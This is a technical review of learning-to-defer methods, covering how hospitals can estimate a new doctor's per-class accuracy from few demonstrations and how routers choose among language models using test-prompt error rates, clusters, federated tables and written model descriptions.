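A deferral rule that adapts to new experts needs demonstrations from each new expert, cases labeled by the training experts, and enough training experts to represent the population. At a hospital, for example, a new doctor spends part of her first shift on demonstrations. The hospital collects the training labels only once, but it may need thousands of them, and it can't train on kinds of doctor it has never employed.

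### Demonstrations from the newcomer

If an expert is right with probability a, an estimate of a from n demonstrations has a standard error of

√[a(1 − a) / n].

For an expert who is right 80% of the time, 50 demonstrations give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of about 0.06, which is small enough to distinguish her from someone who is right 60% of the time. If those demonstrations are split evenly over ten classes, each class gets five, and the standard error for each class is about 0.18. If one class is cats, she has a 26% chance of labeling three or fewer of the five cat examples correctly, which would make her look 60% accurate or worse on cats. Halving either standard error takes four times as many demonstrations.

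Rough estimates can still support good decisions, because all that matters is whether the expert is better than the classifier. For the skin lesion from the first section, the classifier's chance of being right is 0.62, doctor A's is 0.80 and doctor B's is 0.50. Suppose each doctor is on duty half the time, and the system has only some of the current doctor's past answers on lesions just like this one. With Bayes' rule, the best decisions give these accuracies:

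| Demonstrations on similar lesions | Chance of a right answer | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average-expert rule) | 0.650 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.662 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.675 | 42% |
| 10 | 0.689 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.699 | 82% |
| 50 | 0.708 | 97% |
| Doctor known | 0.710 | 100% |

Only demonstrations on similar lesions count here, so a context set of 50 spread over ten classes corresponds to the row for five. There are also more than two kinds of real doctors. When a doctor's accuracy is close to 0.62, it is hard to tell whether they are more accurate than the classifier, but misjudging this makes little difference.

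### Finding an expert's best class

Strong and colleagues use a training loss that credits an expert only for her best class, so the context set has to identify that class. They prove a bound on how many demonstrations this takes. Let K be the number of classes and Δ the expert's lead, meaning her accuracy on her best class minus her accuracy on the next best. With equal counts per class, the estimated best class is the true one with probability at least 1 − δ if each class has at least

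2 ln(2K/δ) / Δ²

demonstrations. Equal counts matter because the uniform prior pulls an estimate from a short record more strongly towards 0.5.

For seven classes and 95% confidence, the bound is 46 demonstrations per class (322 in total) when the lead is 0.5, and 282 per class (1,974 in total) when it is 0.2. Strong and colleagues had 15 per class on all four of their medical datasets.

The bound has to hold for any set of accuracies, so it can be very pessimistic. A doctor who is right on 90% of one class and 40% of the other six has a lead of 0.5. With 15 demonstrations per class, her best class has the highest observed accuracy more than 99% of the time. But 15 is too few when the lead is small. If she is right on 80% of one class and 60% of the others, her best class has the highest observed accuracy, without a tie, only about 55% of the time.

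The simulated experts in these tests were an easy case because they never made a mistake on their speciality. At an overlap probability of 0.2, another class almost never matches the speciality's record of 15 correct out of 15. At 0.8, at least one other class matches it in about 31% of HAM10000 context sets, but mistaking another class for the speciality then matters less because the expert is right about 83% of the time on the other classes.

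Equal counts can also be hard to collect. If a diagnosis makes up 2% of cases, a random sample needs about 750 cases to include 15 examples of it, so a clinic would have to select demonstrations of rare diagnoses from its archive.

### Correcting a wrong self-assessment

An expert's own estimate of her accuracy can replace some demonstrations, but if she is wrong, it takes extra demonstrations to correct her. Suppose the prior has mean μ₀ and counts as S cases, and her true accuracy on the class is θ. Strong and colleagues show that the profile's estimate is within ε of θ, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of demonstrations of that class reaches the larger of

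S(|μ₀ − θ| − ε/2) / (ε/2) and 2 ln(2/δ) / ε².

The doctor who says she recognises 95% of melanomas actually recognises 60%. Suppose her claim counts as ten cases and the error must be below 0.1 with 95% confidence. The term for the wrong claim then requires 60 melanomas, and the term for chance variation requires 738. After she gets 36 of 60 melanomas right, the estimate has fallen to 0.65, so most of the effect of her claim is gone. The bound would require the 738 even if she had claimed nothing. The bound is also pessimistic, since a normal approximation without a prior gives about 90.

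In a simulation on HAM10000, the expert was right on 95% of benign keratoses and 40% of everything else. An accurate prior on her expertise helped about as much as 50 demonstrations. A prior that placed her expertise in the wrong class lowered system accuracy, but this loss shrank quickly with more demonstrations.

### Longer and shorter records

More demonstrations did not always help. In tests on blood cells, Strong and colleagues varied how many demonstrations they collected from each expert and how many they drew from that pool to build a profile. For out-of-population experts, system accuracy averaged over all budgets generally rose as the pool grew. With 90 demonstrations per profile, accuracy levelled off at a pool of about 800 to 1,600.

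With a pool of 800, profiles built from 90 demonstrations scored 0.824, and profiles built from 190 scored 0.802. This drop may be due to chance, because results in the main test varied by about 0.03 between groups of simulated experts. The main test reached 0.83 with a pool of only 120, so a much larger pool probably helps little.

The learned encoder reached 0.647 with 90 demonstrations from a pool of 800, and its results changed less with the number of demonstrations or the size of the pool. A shortage of demonstrations therefore seems to explain little of its trouble with unfamiliar experts.

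With very short records, a weak expert can look good by luck. An expert who is right on 30% of cases in her best class gets two out of two right 9% of the time. Strong and colleagues simulated such experts alongside better ones, giving them two demonstrations from their best class and one from each other class. The method discounts short records by subtracting one standard deviation from the estimated accuracy. With the discount, the weak experts were right on 15.2% of the cases deferred to them, compared with 12.6% without it. System accuracy rose only from 0.615 to 0.621. A longer record is a stronger safeguard, because the 9% chance of a perfect score falls to 0.2% with five demonstrations.

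### Labels from the training experts

The population loss uses the training experts' answers for both ordinary training cases and context sets. The competence profile avoids most of this labelling because its loss needs experts' answers only for the context sets. The table compares the two for the blood-cell experiment by Strong and colleagues, which had four training experts. The times assume ten seconds per cell.

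| What the experts label | Labels per expert | Labels in total | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every training image | 11,959 | 47,836 | 33 hours |
| Context sets only | 120 | 480 | 20 minutes |

The second approach needs about 100 times fewer labels, but that is compared with the most label-intensive way to train a set encoder. The population loss also works when only one expert answers each image. Training this way would take about 12,000 labels in total, or 3,000 per expert, which is 25 times as many as the context sets contain. It's unclear how much this would reduce accuracy, because Tailor and colleagues used answers from all ten training experts in their image experiments.

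### Predicting the answers an expert didn't give

A hospital can also collect a few answers and generate the rest. *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* (Hemmer, Thede and colleagues, 2023) does this for one expert in three steps.

1. Train an image network on the correct answers for all training images, and keep the features it computes.
2. Train a small model on those features to predict whether the expert will be right or wrong. It learns from the few images she labelled and also from the others. When the model is confident about a slightly altered copy of an unlabelled image, training pushes it to make the same prediction for a heavily distorted copy.
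3. Generate an answer for every unlabelled image. This is the correct label if the model predicts that she would be right, and a random wrong label otherwise.

An ordinary deferral method can then train on both the real and generated answers. Hemmer and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100's 20 superclasses, using simulated experts who reliably recognised 60 or 90 of the 100 subclasses. With six real answers per superclass (120 in total), Mozannar and Sontag's method reached about 99% of the accuracy it had with the expert's answers to all 40,000 training images.

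They also used a real radiologist's answers on whether chest X-rays showed airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs. With twelve answers, six per class, the system again reached about 99% of the accuracy it had with full labels. It did better than either the radiologist or the classifier alone.

Twelve answers can't show much about a radiologist's particular strengths, and the small model may have learned little more than that the radiologist is usually right. Hemmer and colleagues scored its predictions with a measure that combines precision and recall, with more weight on precision. In one version, the score was 90.7% with four answers, 92.6% with 12 and 92.0% with 500. A model that always predicted "right" would score 92.3% for a radiologist who was right on 90.5% of the images.

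That can be enough for good deferral, because the system then defers when the classifier is unsure. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, the score for the weaker expert rose from about 80% with 40 answers to 87% with 5,000, so the extra answers there did contain information about particular images.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* estimates that a trained rule needs more than 11,000 answers per expert to overtake the conformal method. This seems to conflict with the results above because it uses a different measure of success. The two methods were less than half a percentage point apart in that paper, so a rule at 99% of its full accuracy would still have scored below the conformal method.

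Generated answers could also hide an expert's weakness with particular patients. Hemmer and colleagues compared accuracy across five age groups of X-ray patients and found no evidence of a systematic increase in bias. However, the average deviation between age groups was 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points larger with generated answers for all three deferral methods they tried. The gap between men and women shrank for two of the three.

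Giving six answers per class is roughly as much work for a new doctor as providing a context set for a set encoder. The hospital has more work, though, because it has to train another prediction model and another deferral rule whenever a doctor joins.

### Generating answers for a whole population

In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen use one model to generate answers for all the training experts. A set encoder turns each expert's few labels into a representation, which the shared model uses to predict whether that expert would label another image correctly. Because the experts share a model, labels from one can improve the predictions for the rest. The researchers then use the generated answers to train the adaptive rules of Tailor and colleagues.

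Ten experts labeling all 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images would provide 450,000 labels. Ramgolam and colleagues got the results below from 100 labels per expert, or 1,000 in total. The last column shows the better result from the two set encoders, one with attention and one without.

| Images | Real labels per expert | Classifier alone | Average-expert model | Best adaptive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
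| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 76.3% | 85.8% | 89.1% |
| Traffic signs | 86 | 74.8% | 90.2% | 92.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100 | 90.4% | 91.8% | 93.2% |

Deferral raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 12.8 percentage points, but the average-expert model already raised it by 9.5. Information about which expert was available added only about three points. Each expert in this test knew eight of the ten classes, so any of them could help with most images.

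Information about the individual expert helped more when experts were weak. With experts who knew only two classes, the set encoder beat the average-expert model by 10.9 points, although every model still did worse than the classifier alone. Ramgolam and colleagues reported no comparison between generated and real labels for these experts, so it is unclear whether the generated labels contributed to the poor results.

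The simulated experts also made generation unusually easy. Each was always right on some classes and always wrong on the others, so one answer per class would show where an expert was right and wrong. Real doctors are less consistent. A doctor who is right on 90% of moles has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake on ten moles, and the model may extend that mistake to every similar mole. Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the initial labels can do disproportionate harm, and that their method needs an initial set in which the expert is consistently right or consistently wrong on each type of image.

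Generating more answers doesn't solve this problem. At 80% accuracy, ten real answers per class give an estimate of the expert's accuracy on that class with a standard error of about 0.13. If a doctor who is 80% accurate on moles happens to get only six of ten right, a model that fits those answers closely will generate thousands more at about 60% accuracy. The deferral rule is then trained on them as if they were independent observations.

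### The number of training experts

No published experiment appears to vary the number of training experts and measure accuracy with unseen ones. Tailor and colleagues trained on ten experts in all their image experiments, and Ramgolam and colleagues also used ten. Strong and colleagues used between two and six training experts, depending on the dataset, so the effect of the number of experts can't be separated from that of the images and classes.

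Other researchers have varied the number of experts only when the same experts are available in training and in use. Liu and colleagues, for example, compared pools of two, four, six and eight experts. In their test on tissue images, only two of the experts were pathologists, and they simulated the rest with the same settings. This comparison measures how well a rule handles a larger pool of known experts, not whether training on more people helps with an expert not seen in training.

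The bound by Wakayama and Suzuki suggests that adding training experts could reduce an error that more answers from the same experts can't. It doesn't give a usable number for deferral, but counting specialities gives a rough estimate of how many experts are needed. A learned encoder can't be expected to make good use of an expert's skill on keratoses if no training expert was good at them. If each expert has one speciality, drawn at random from seven lesion types, it takes 18 experts on average to cover all seven, and about 32 for a 95% chance of doing so. With ten classes, the average is 29.

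Ten training experts may have been enough in the test by Ramgolam and colleagues because few distinct experts were possible. Each expert knew eight neighbouring classes in a circle of ten, which allows only ten different profiles. If the new experts were built in the same way, the training experts may already have covered every profile. A hospital can't count on this, because its doctors' strengths aren't limited to so few profiles.

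A hospital with a budget of 10,000 labels could ask ten doctors for 1,000 each or 100 doctors for 100 each. The larger group would cover more kinds of doctor, but each doctor's record would be noisier. It is probably the better choice for a set encoder, which can pool evidence across doctors but can't learn about a kind of doctor missing from the training data. A small hospital may not have 100 doctors to ask.

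The weighted sum of profile means and the conformal method need no training experts. But neither can learn what doctors have in common, such as the kinds of mole most of them miss, so everything the rule uses about a new doctor has to come from her short record.

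## How can test prompts tell a router what a new language model is good at?

A doctor's record is short because she has to spend working time producing it, but a language model can answer hundreds of questions in minutes. A company can therefore give one fixed set of test prompts to every model it might use and describe each model by its mistakes on them. A router, a deferral rule that chooses among several language models, can use these descriptions to decide which model should answer a live prompt. Other routers take a description of the model, or examples of its answers, as part of their input.

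### Why a new release has no score

Most routers first turn the prompt into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that places prompts with similar meanings close together. A simple router then predicts the chance that model m will get prompt x wrong:

γ_m(x) = w_m · φ(x) + b_m.

Here φ(x) is the embedding, and engineers have fitted the weight vector w_m and the constant b_m to model m's past mistakes. When a provider releases a new model, the formula needs a new weight vector, and the existing ones don't determine it. The same problem arose in the first section, where the network had no output for Doctor C.

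The company could leave the new model out, but then it gains nothing from the release. It could also collect the model's answers and fit a vector to them, but with an embedding of 768 numbers and a few hundred answers, the fit can easily pick up chance patterns.

Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, replace the fitted vector with one that they compute from the model's mistakes. They write the predicted chance of a mistake by model h as

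γ(x, h) = Φ(x) · Ψ(h),

where Φ turns the prompt into K numbers and Ψ turns the model into K numbers. Ψ starts from an error vector, which has a 1 for every test prompt the model got wrong and a 0 for every one it got right. Computing it takes only the model's answers, so it also works for models that a company can reach only through a provider's interface. When Jitkrittum and colleagues presented the work at a machine learning conference in 2026, they named the method UniRoute.

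The older design is a special case in which Ψ(h) is a vector with a 1 in the model's own position and 0s elsewhere. A new model has no position in that vector, but it can still answer the test prompts.

### The best rule when models have prices

A router usually has to keep average spending within a budget. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the best rule then picks, for each prompt, the model with the smallest value of

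P(h is wrong | x) + λ · c(h),

where c(h) is the model's price per prompt and λ converts money into mistakes. Suppose an operator would pay up to 20 cents to avoid one wrong answer. Each extra cent then counts as 1/20 of a mistake, or 0.05. If λ is zero, the rule picks the most accurate model, and as λ grows, it moves towards the cheapest.

Each model's total depends only on that model, so adding a new model doesn't change the other totals. But under a fixed budget, the operator may have to reset λ when the pool changes, because a cheap and accurate new model, for example, frees money for harder prompts.

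### An error rate for each cluster

The rule needs an estimate of how likely each model is to be wrong on a prompt that nobody has tested. The simplest version of the method estimates this from similar prompts:

1. Turn a large collection of training prompts into embeddings and sort them into K clusters. The K-means algorithm does this by assigning each prompt to the nearest cluster centre, moving each centre to the mean of its prompts, and repeating.
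2. Have the new model answer the test prompts, whose correct answers are known. Assign each test prompt to its nearest cluster and record the model's error rate in every cluster.
3. For a live prompt, find the nearest cluster, look up each model's error rate there, add the price penalties and choose the smallest total.

The K error rates work like the means in a competence profile, with clusters in place of classes. General prompts don't share a list of classes, so the clusters have to come from the prompts themselves.

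Suppose a company has one model, the incumbent, and is considering a new one that costs a cent more per prompt. At the operator's exchange rate, that extra cent gives the new model a price penalty of 0.05.

| Cluster | New model's error rate | With penalty | Incumbent's error rate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | New model |
| Law | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | Incumbent |
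| Mathematics | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.30 | Incumbent |

The new model is more accurate on both programming and mathematics, but the router chooses it only for programming. On 100 programming prompts, it costs an extra dollar and makes ten fewer mistakes, which is 10 cents per mistake avoided. On 100 mathematics prompts, it also costs an extra dollar but makes only two fewer mistakes, and 50 cents per mistake avoided is more than the operator would pay. If the price difference fell below 0.4 cents per prompt, the router would choose the new model for mathematics too.

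If the three clusters are equally common, the incumbent alone gets 78.3% of prompts right and the new model alone gets 74%. Sending the programming prompts to the new model raises system accuracy to 81.7%, but a company that compared only the models' overall accuracy would reject the new model.

These choices depend on measured error rates, which vary by chance. With 100 test prompts per cluster and independent mistakes, the new model's measured lead on programming has roughly a one in six chance of falling below 0.05, and the router would then keep sending programming prompts to the incumbent. It would take about 4,100 prompts for the gap of 0.02 on mathematics to exceed two standard errors. But misjudging mathematics does less harm, because the two totals differ by only 0.03.

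Using more clusters makes the prompts within each one more alike, but leaves fewer test prompts to measure each error rate. Jitkrittum and colleagues choose the number of clusters, K, by trying different values on the training models. They describe those models with 60% of the prompts, but a new model with only 10%. This could lead them to choose too many clusters, because the training models have six times as many answers per cluster.

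### Learning which clusters a prompt resembles

A prompt about software licences may belong partly to programming and partly to law, so in a second version of the method, Jitkrittum and colleagues give each prompt a weight for every cluster. The weight for cluster k is proportional to exp(θ_k · φ(x)), and the weights sum to one. They predict a model's chance of a mistake on the prompt by averaging its cluster error rates using these weights. They fit the numbers θ_k to the training models' right and wrong answers, then keep them fixed for new models.

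Suppose the licence prompt gets a weight of 0.7 for programming and 0.3 for law. The new model's predicted error is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.19, or 0.24 with the penalty. The incumbent's is 0.185, so the incumbent should answer. The first version would assign the prompt to its nearest cluster, and would choose the new model if that cluster was programming. For a mixture of these two clusters, the router should choose the new model only when the programming weight is above 0.86.

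The learned weights can use information that embeddings miss, such as which prompts the same models tend to get wrong. But the weights depend on the training models, so they could fit a new model badly if its mistakes follow a different pattern. The first version avoids this risk because it uses the training models only to choose K.

### What the risk bound covers

Both versions assume that a model's error rate in a cluster is close to its chance of being wrong on the prompt in hand. Jitkrittum and colleagues bound the cost of this assumption. They treat prompts as coming from K hidden groups and compare a router that knows every group's true error rates with the best possible router. Under a technical regularity condition, the extra error is at most

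the average over prompts of max |P(h is wrong | x, k) − Ψ_k(h)|,

where Ψ_k(h) is model h's error rate in group k, and the maximum covers all the models in the pool and all the groups. The bound is small when every group contains prompts of similar difficulty for each model.

Suppose half the mathematics prompts are short and half are long. The new model is wrong on 10% of the short ones and 46% of the long ones, an average of 28%, while the incumbent is wrong on 30% of both. The best router would send only the short prompts to the new model. Its average total, including the price penalty, would be (0.15 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.225. The cluster router sends all the prompts to the incumbent, for a total of 0.30. This is 0.075 higher than the best router's total, well within the 0.18 that the bound allows for this cluster.

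The proof in the appendix ends with twice the amount stated in the theorem, so the theorem seems to be missing a factor of two. The smaller amount is still correct for error plus price penalty when each prompt belongs to exactly one cluster. In that case, the chosen model's average error in the cluster equals its recorded rate, so the router's actual total equals its estimated total. The best router can improve on that total only where some model's chance of being wrong differs from its cluster rate, and by no more than the largest such difference. With partial membership, these differences need not cancel, and the factor of two may be necessary.

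Using more test prompts doesn't reduce this bound, because it already assumes the error rates are known exactly. The bound also leaves out sampling error from having few test prompts and any difference between test prompts and live ones.

### Tests on models held out of training

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested the method on three collections of language model answers. EmbedLLM has answers from 112 models, and they held out a third of these. MixInstruct and RouterBench each have answers from 11 models, and they held out about half. In each collection, they used 60% of the prompts for training, 10% to describe the held-out models and 30% for the final evaluation.

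They compared the cluster methods with three other routers. A prompt-blind router ignores the prompt and uses whichever model, or random mix of two models, is best for the budget. A nearest-neighbour router estimates a model's error from the test prompts closest to the live one, so it can also accept new models, but it does not use the training prompts. The third router, which they call clairvoyant, has an output for every model and also trains on the held-out models' answers. Its performance is an estimate of what a router could achieve if no model were new.

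For each router, the table gives the area under its accuracy-cost curve, its highest accuracy at any cost, and the share of the best held-out model's cost at which it matches that model. The first three columns of figures are for EmbedLLM, where cost means the model's number of parameters. RouterBench uses actual prices.

| Router | Area | Highest accuracy | Cost to match best model | Same, MixInstruct | Same, RouterBench |
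|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-blind | 0.611 | 65.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.634 | 68.3% | 51% | 94% | 96.2% |
| Clusters | 0.650 | 69.3% | 35% | 96% | 96.1% |
| Learned assignment | 0.638 | 67.8% | 44% | 93% | 97.1% |
| Clairvoyant | 0.657 | 69.9% | 32% | 85% | 98.9% |

On EmbedLLM, clusters achieved about 85% of the clairvoyant router's improvement in area over the prompt-blind router, with a sixth as many answers from each held-out model. Nearest neighbours achieved half of the clairvoyant router's improvement. Learning the assignment made the results worse on this collection, so the training models' mistakes added little that applied to the new models.

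The savings were small on the other two collections. On RouterBench, every router's highest accuracy was 78.2% or 78.3%, so choosing a model for each prompt hardly improved on always using the best one. A pool of five or six models may contain one that is best at nearly everything, and then no description of the models can help much at the top of the price range. Clusters did help at lower budgets on RouterBench, raising the area from 0.692 to 0.720.

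Jitkrittum and colleagues held out a random third of an existing pool of models. Those models resemble the ones used in training, but a new release may be better than all of them. This matters little for the plain cluster version, which learns almost nothing from the training models, but it is a more serious gap in the evidence for the learned assignment.

The 2025 experiments also lacked a router retrained on the new models' test answers, which is what a company would otherwise use. A summary of the 2026 version of *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* on the website Papernotes includes this comparison, with a few hundred test prompts and a third of the models held out. It gives these costs for matching the best held-out model:

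| Router | EmbedLLM | SPROUT | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | 35.9% | 80.9% | 74.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 45.9% | 29.6% | 43.7% |
| Clusters | 33.7% | 19.6% | 56.9% |
| Learned assignment | 33.1% | 23.4% | 34.9% |

If the summary is accurate, retraining did nearly as well on EmbedLLM but much worse on the other two collections, probably because it overfitted the short records. No version was best on all three collections. Learning the assignment helped a good deal on Headlines, where plain clusters did worse than nearest neighbours. SPROUT and Headlines have only 15 and 12 models, so these differences are based on four or five held-out models at a time.

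### Adding models when the prompts are private

One company may not have enough test prompts to measure a new model in every cluster. Several companies could pool theirs, but the prompts may contain customer conversations or internal code. In *Federate the Router*, Askin, Patel and colleagues (2026) used federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model without sending each other their data. They used RouterBench to simulate ten organisations, each with its own mix of tasks. Each training prompt had an answer from only one model.

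For the cluster router, each client groups its own prompts into 15 clusters and sends the cluster centres and sizes to a server, which merges them into 20 shared clusters. Each client then sends back every model's average accuracy and price in each shared cluster, along with the number of answers used to calculate them. If the new model gets 10 of 40 programming prompts wrong at one client and 1 of 10 at another, the server records an error rate of 11/50 = 0.22. Averaging the two error rates without the counts would give 0.175.

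Askin and colleagues also built a neural router. A shared trunk converts the embedding into 512 numbers, and a separate head for each model uses those numbers to predict that model's accuracy and price. The clients train copies of the router on their own data, and the server averages the weights.

To test how these routers take in new releases, Askin and colleagues withheld three of the 11 models during training. Each client then ran the three models on 10% of its prompts. The two routers used those answers differently:

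- In the cluster router, the clients computed the new models' averages and the server added them to its table. The clusters and all the old entries stayed as they were.
- In the neural router, the clients trained a new head for each added model and kept the trunk and the old heads fixed. Each head has 1,026 weights, out of about 670,000 in the whole router.

Adding a head takes much less computation than retraining the router, but it still needs gradient steps and settings such as a learning rate, and it can overfit. It also relies on a trunk that was trained to predict the old models' results. If a new model fails on prompts that the trunk doesn't distinguish from other prompts, no head can correct this. The cluster table has a similar limit, since it gives every prompt in a cluster the same estimate.

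Both routers offered a better trade-off between accuracy and cost after the expansion. Askin and colleagues reported the same result on a second collection, where they withheld two of 14 models. Their graphs compare each router before and after the new models were added. Adding better or cheaper models is likely to produce some gain, so the comparison shows that the new models were useful but not how close the routers came to the performance of fully retrained ones.

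Sharing has a clearer benefit in their main test, which had no new models. Shared cluster routers had an average area of 0.747, and routers that clients built alone had 0.655. When they split the same data among 40 clients, the shared router scored 0.749, while the separate ones fell to 0.584. A client with few prompts can't fill in a table of 20 clusters and 11 models by itself.

Real clients would also choose which model answers which prompt. If they send their hardest programming prompts to the strongest model, its error rate in the programming cluster will look too high. The simulation assigned models without regard to difficulty, and the theory for the cluster router assumes that clients' records cover every model evenly. Running a new model on a random sample of prompts avoids the problem for that model, but the old entries in the table may still be biased.

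Askin and colleagues prove a bound that includes two sources of error missing from the earlier one. The shortfall from the best router is at most

2L · d + 2L · s + 2B · √[ln(2KM/δ) / (2n)],

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d is the average distance from a live prompt to its cluster centre, s is the largest difference between training and live prompts in any cluster, and L limits how quickly a model's quality can change as the embedding changes. K and M are the numbers of clusters and models, n is the smallest number of answers from any model in any cluster, and B is one plus λ times the highest price.

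With 20 clusters, 11 models, 95% confidence and no price penalty, the last term is 0.43 when n is 100. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1,800 answers from every model in every cluster. As with the bounds in the previous section, this is far more than a router needs in practice. The term s is harder to reduce, because collecting more test prompts of the wrong kind doesn't change it.

### When live prompts differ from the test prompts

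Some changes in live prompts don't affect the router's choices. If the company's users start asking more about law and less about programming, the error rates within each cluster can stay the same. If they do, the best model for each cluster also stays the same, and the table remains correct. System accuracy and spending will change, so the operator may need to adjust λ.

A change in the prompts within a cluster is worse. Suppose the programming test prompts are short exercises, while users paste in whole files. The new model might be wrong on 30% of the users' prompts and the incumbent on 20%. The router would still send them to the new model, which costs a cent more per prompt and makes more mistakes. It would also assign a prompt unlike anything in the test set to the nearest cluster.

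Jitkrittum and colleagues tested a large shift in data by building routers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and evaluating them on EmbedLLM. One version of the cluster method described each prompt by seven yes-or-no attributes related to difficulty instead of a full embedding.

| Router | Area | Highest accuracy | Cost to match best model |
|---|---|---|---|
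| Prompt-blind | 0.507 | 51.9% | Never matched it |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.472 | 52.1% | Never matched it |
| Clusters of embeddings | 0.529 | 54.5% | Never matched it |
| Clusters of attributes | 0.545 | 55.8% | 97% |

Clusters still beat the prompt-blind router, but three of the four routers did worse at every price than using the best model for everything. The attributes worked best, perhaps because a hard question in one collection resembles a hard question in another even when the topics differ. This test was harsher than a change in topic alone because the measure of quality also changed. EmbedLLM scores correctness, while Chatbot Arena records preferences.

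A milder shift did less damage. *LLM Router* (2026) trained several routers on 4,722 science and technology questions and tested them on 3,503 questions from the humanities and social sciences. A nearest-neighbour router scored 0.43 percentage points lower than the same router trained on all subjects, and the paper's own neural router scored 0.74 points lower. GraphRouter, which represents models, prompts and tasks as a network of connected points, had been the most accurate router on familiar subjects, but it fell 5.68 points, from 91.29% to 85.61%. The routers had seen all nine language models in training, and the paper doesn't guarantee that its own router will work with an unseen pool.

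It isn't clear that describing prompts by difficulty is generally safer. *SeLMRoute* (2026) describes prompts by properties such as how much reasoning and exactness they require. Every representation it tested became less accurate on a dataset left out of training. The paper's own representation remained competitive, but a general text embedding had the highest accuracy, 67.31%, when an entire task domain was left out.

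The way researchers divide the prompts can hide these losses. If they split one collection at random, every type of prompt appears in both parts. *False Floors* (2026), which examines routing for safety-related prompts, compared random splits with splits that held out whole groups of prompts. Under random splits, the selected rule sent different prompts to different models, but with groups held out, it sent every prompt to the same model. The size of the effect varied up to 2.4-fold depending on how the prompts were divided, and a preplanned test on another safety benchmark found a clear but small effect. Jitkrittum and colleagues' main results come from random splits, so they probably overstate what a company would gain on unfamiliar prompts.

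The most direct remedy is to sample test prompts from live traffic and find their correct answers, as the clients in the federated system do with their own prompts. The table can also be extended as new users join. When Askin and colleagues added three clients whose tasks made up 30% of all task types, updating the averages improved the cluster router without any work from the original seven clients.

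A client with very unusual prompts may still be better off using its own records. For such clients, Askin and colleagues mix the shared estimates with local ones, giving more weight to whichever has been more accurate on the client's data. If the shared accuracy estimates for a model are off by 0.3 on average and the local ones by 0.1, the local estimates get a weight of 0.75. This weighting somewhat favours the local estimates because it checks them against the same answers that produced them.

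### When a model has already seen the test prompts

A language model's training data may have included the test prompts and their answers, which would make its measured error rates too low. Suppose the new model has memorised a share f of the programming test prompts and always gets those right. If its error rate on fresh prompts is e, its measured rate is (1 − f) · e, so a measured rate of 0.10 means a true rate of 0.10 / (1 − f). With the price penalty, the router should send programming prompts to the new model only if its true rate is below 0.15. If the model has memorised more than a third of the programming test prompts, its true rate is above 0.15 and the router would be wrong to choose it.

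If the incumbent has memorised as many prompts, the two errors partly cancel. But public benchmarks have usually had more time to enter a newer model's training data, so contamination will tend to favour new releases.

The experiments on held-out models would not reveal this problem. EmbedLLM and RouterBench draw on public benchmarks, and the prompts that describe a model come from the same benchmarks as the prompts that evaluate the router. If a model had memorised both sets, its description would make it look accurate and the evaluation would appear to confirm this. A company can check by writing new prompts of the same kind and comparing the model's error rates on the old and new sets. It should keep the new prompts private and replace them from time to time, since testing a model means sending them to its provider.

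Test prompts also become less useful as models improve. Once every model in the pool gets nearly all of them right, the error rates no longer distinguish the models, even if the models perform differently on harder live prompts.

### When a provider changes the model

A provider can replace the model behind a name without telling its customers. The router then keeps using the old model's error rates. The company can check for such changes by rerunning the test prompts.

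Suppose an update raises the new model's error rate on programming from 0.10 to 0.20. With 100 programming prompts, the company could investigate whenever the model gets 16 or more wrong. This would catch the change 87% of the time and raise a false alarm in 4% of checks when nothing had changed. With 20 prompts and a threshold of five or more wrong, the false alarm rate would be about the same, but the check would catch the change only 37% of the time. A set of 400 test prompts spread over 20 clusters has 20 in each, which may be enough to choose between very different models but is too few to monitor one.

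Checking every cluster also raises more false alarms. If each of 20 clusters has a 4% false alarm rate, more than half of the checks of all 20 would raise at least one false alarm. The company could respond to an alarm by testing that cluster again with more prompts before changing anything.

Once the company has confirmed that a model has changed, it only has to replace the model's old error rates with new ones in the cluster router. With a neural router, it would need to retrain that model's head. If the provider offers dated versions that stay fixed, the company can use one and avoid the problem until the provider withdraws it.

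## Can a router judge a new model from a description or examples in its input?

To describe a new model by its mistakes on test prompts, a company needs correct answers to a few hundred prompts. Some routers need much less. One kind reads a short written description of each model, so a company can add a new release without running it first. Another kind reads a handful of the new model's graded answers and uses what it has learned about other models to predict how the new model would do on other prompts.

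### A router that reads descriptions

Zhang, Feng and You (2025) trained Router-R1, a small language model with three billion parameters, to answer factual questions with help from six larger models. Its prompt contains the question and a short paragraph about each of the six. The router writes out some reasoning, then either answers or sends a query to one of the models. The reply goes into the router's context, and the router can then answer or make another call, up to four calls in total.

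Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the router tries different sequences of steps and training makes the successful ones more likely. A badly formatted attempt earns a reward of −1. Any other attempt earns

(1 − α) · correct + α · cheapness,

where "correct" is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and "cheapness" runs from 0 to 1. In the main experiments α was zero, so price didn't matter.

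GPT-4o wrote the descriptions from the model cards that developers publish. The paper's abstract mentions price, latency and example performance as inputs, but none of the printed descriptions includes a price, a latency figure or a test score. They mostly give a model's size and strengths.

### Two models added by description

Zhang and colleagues tested the router on two unseen models by adding their descriptions to its prompt, without changing its weights. The models were Palmyra-Creative-122B, a creative writing model, and LLaMA3-ChatQA-1.5-8B, which specialises in conversational question answering. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over four sets of questions.

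| Router | Six models | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Router-R1 | 45.8% | 46.3% |
| GraphRouter | 34.4% | 34.5% |
| Classifier built on BERT, a small text network | 28.9% | 30.6% |
| Untrained language model that picks one model | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| The same, but splitting the question into parts first | 30.5% | 25.4% |

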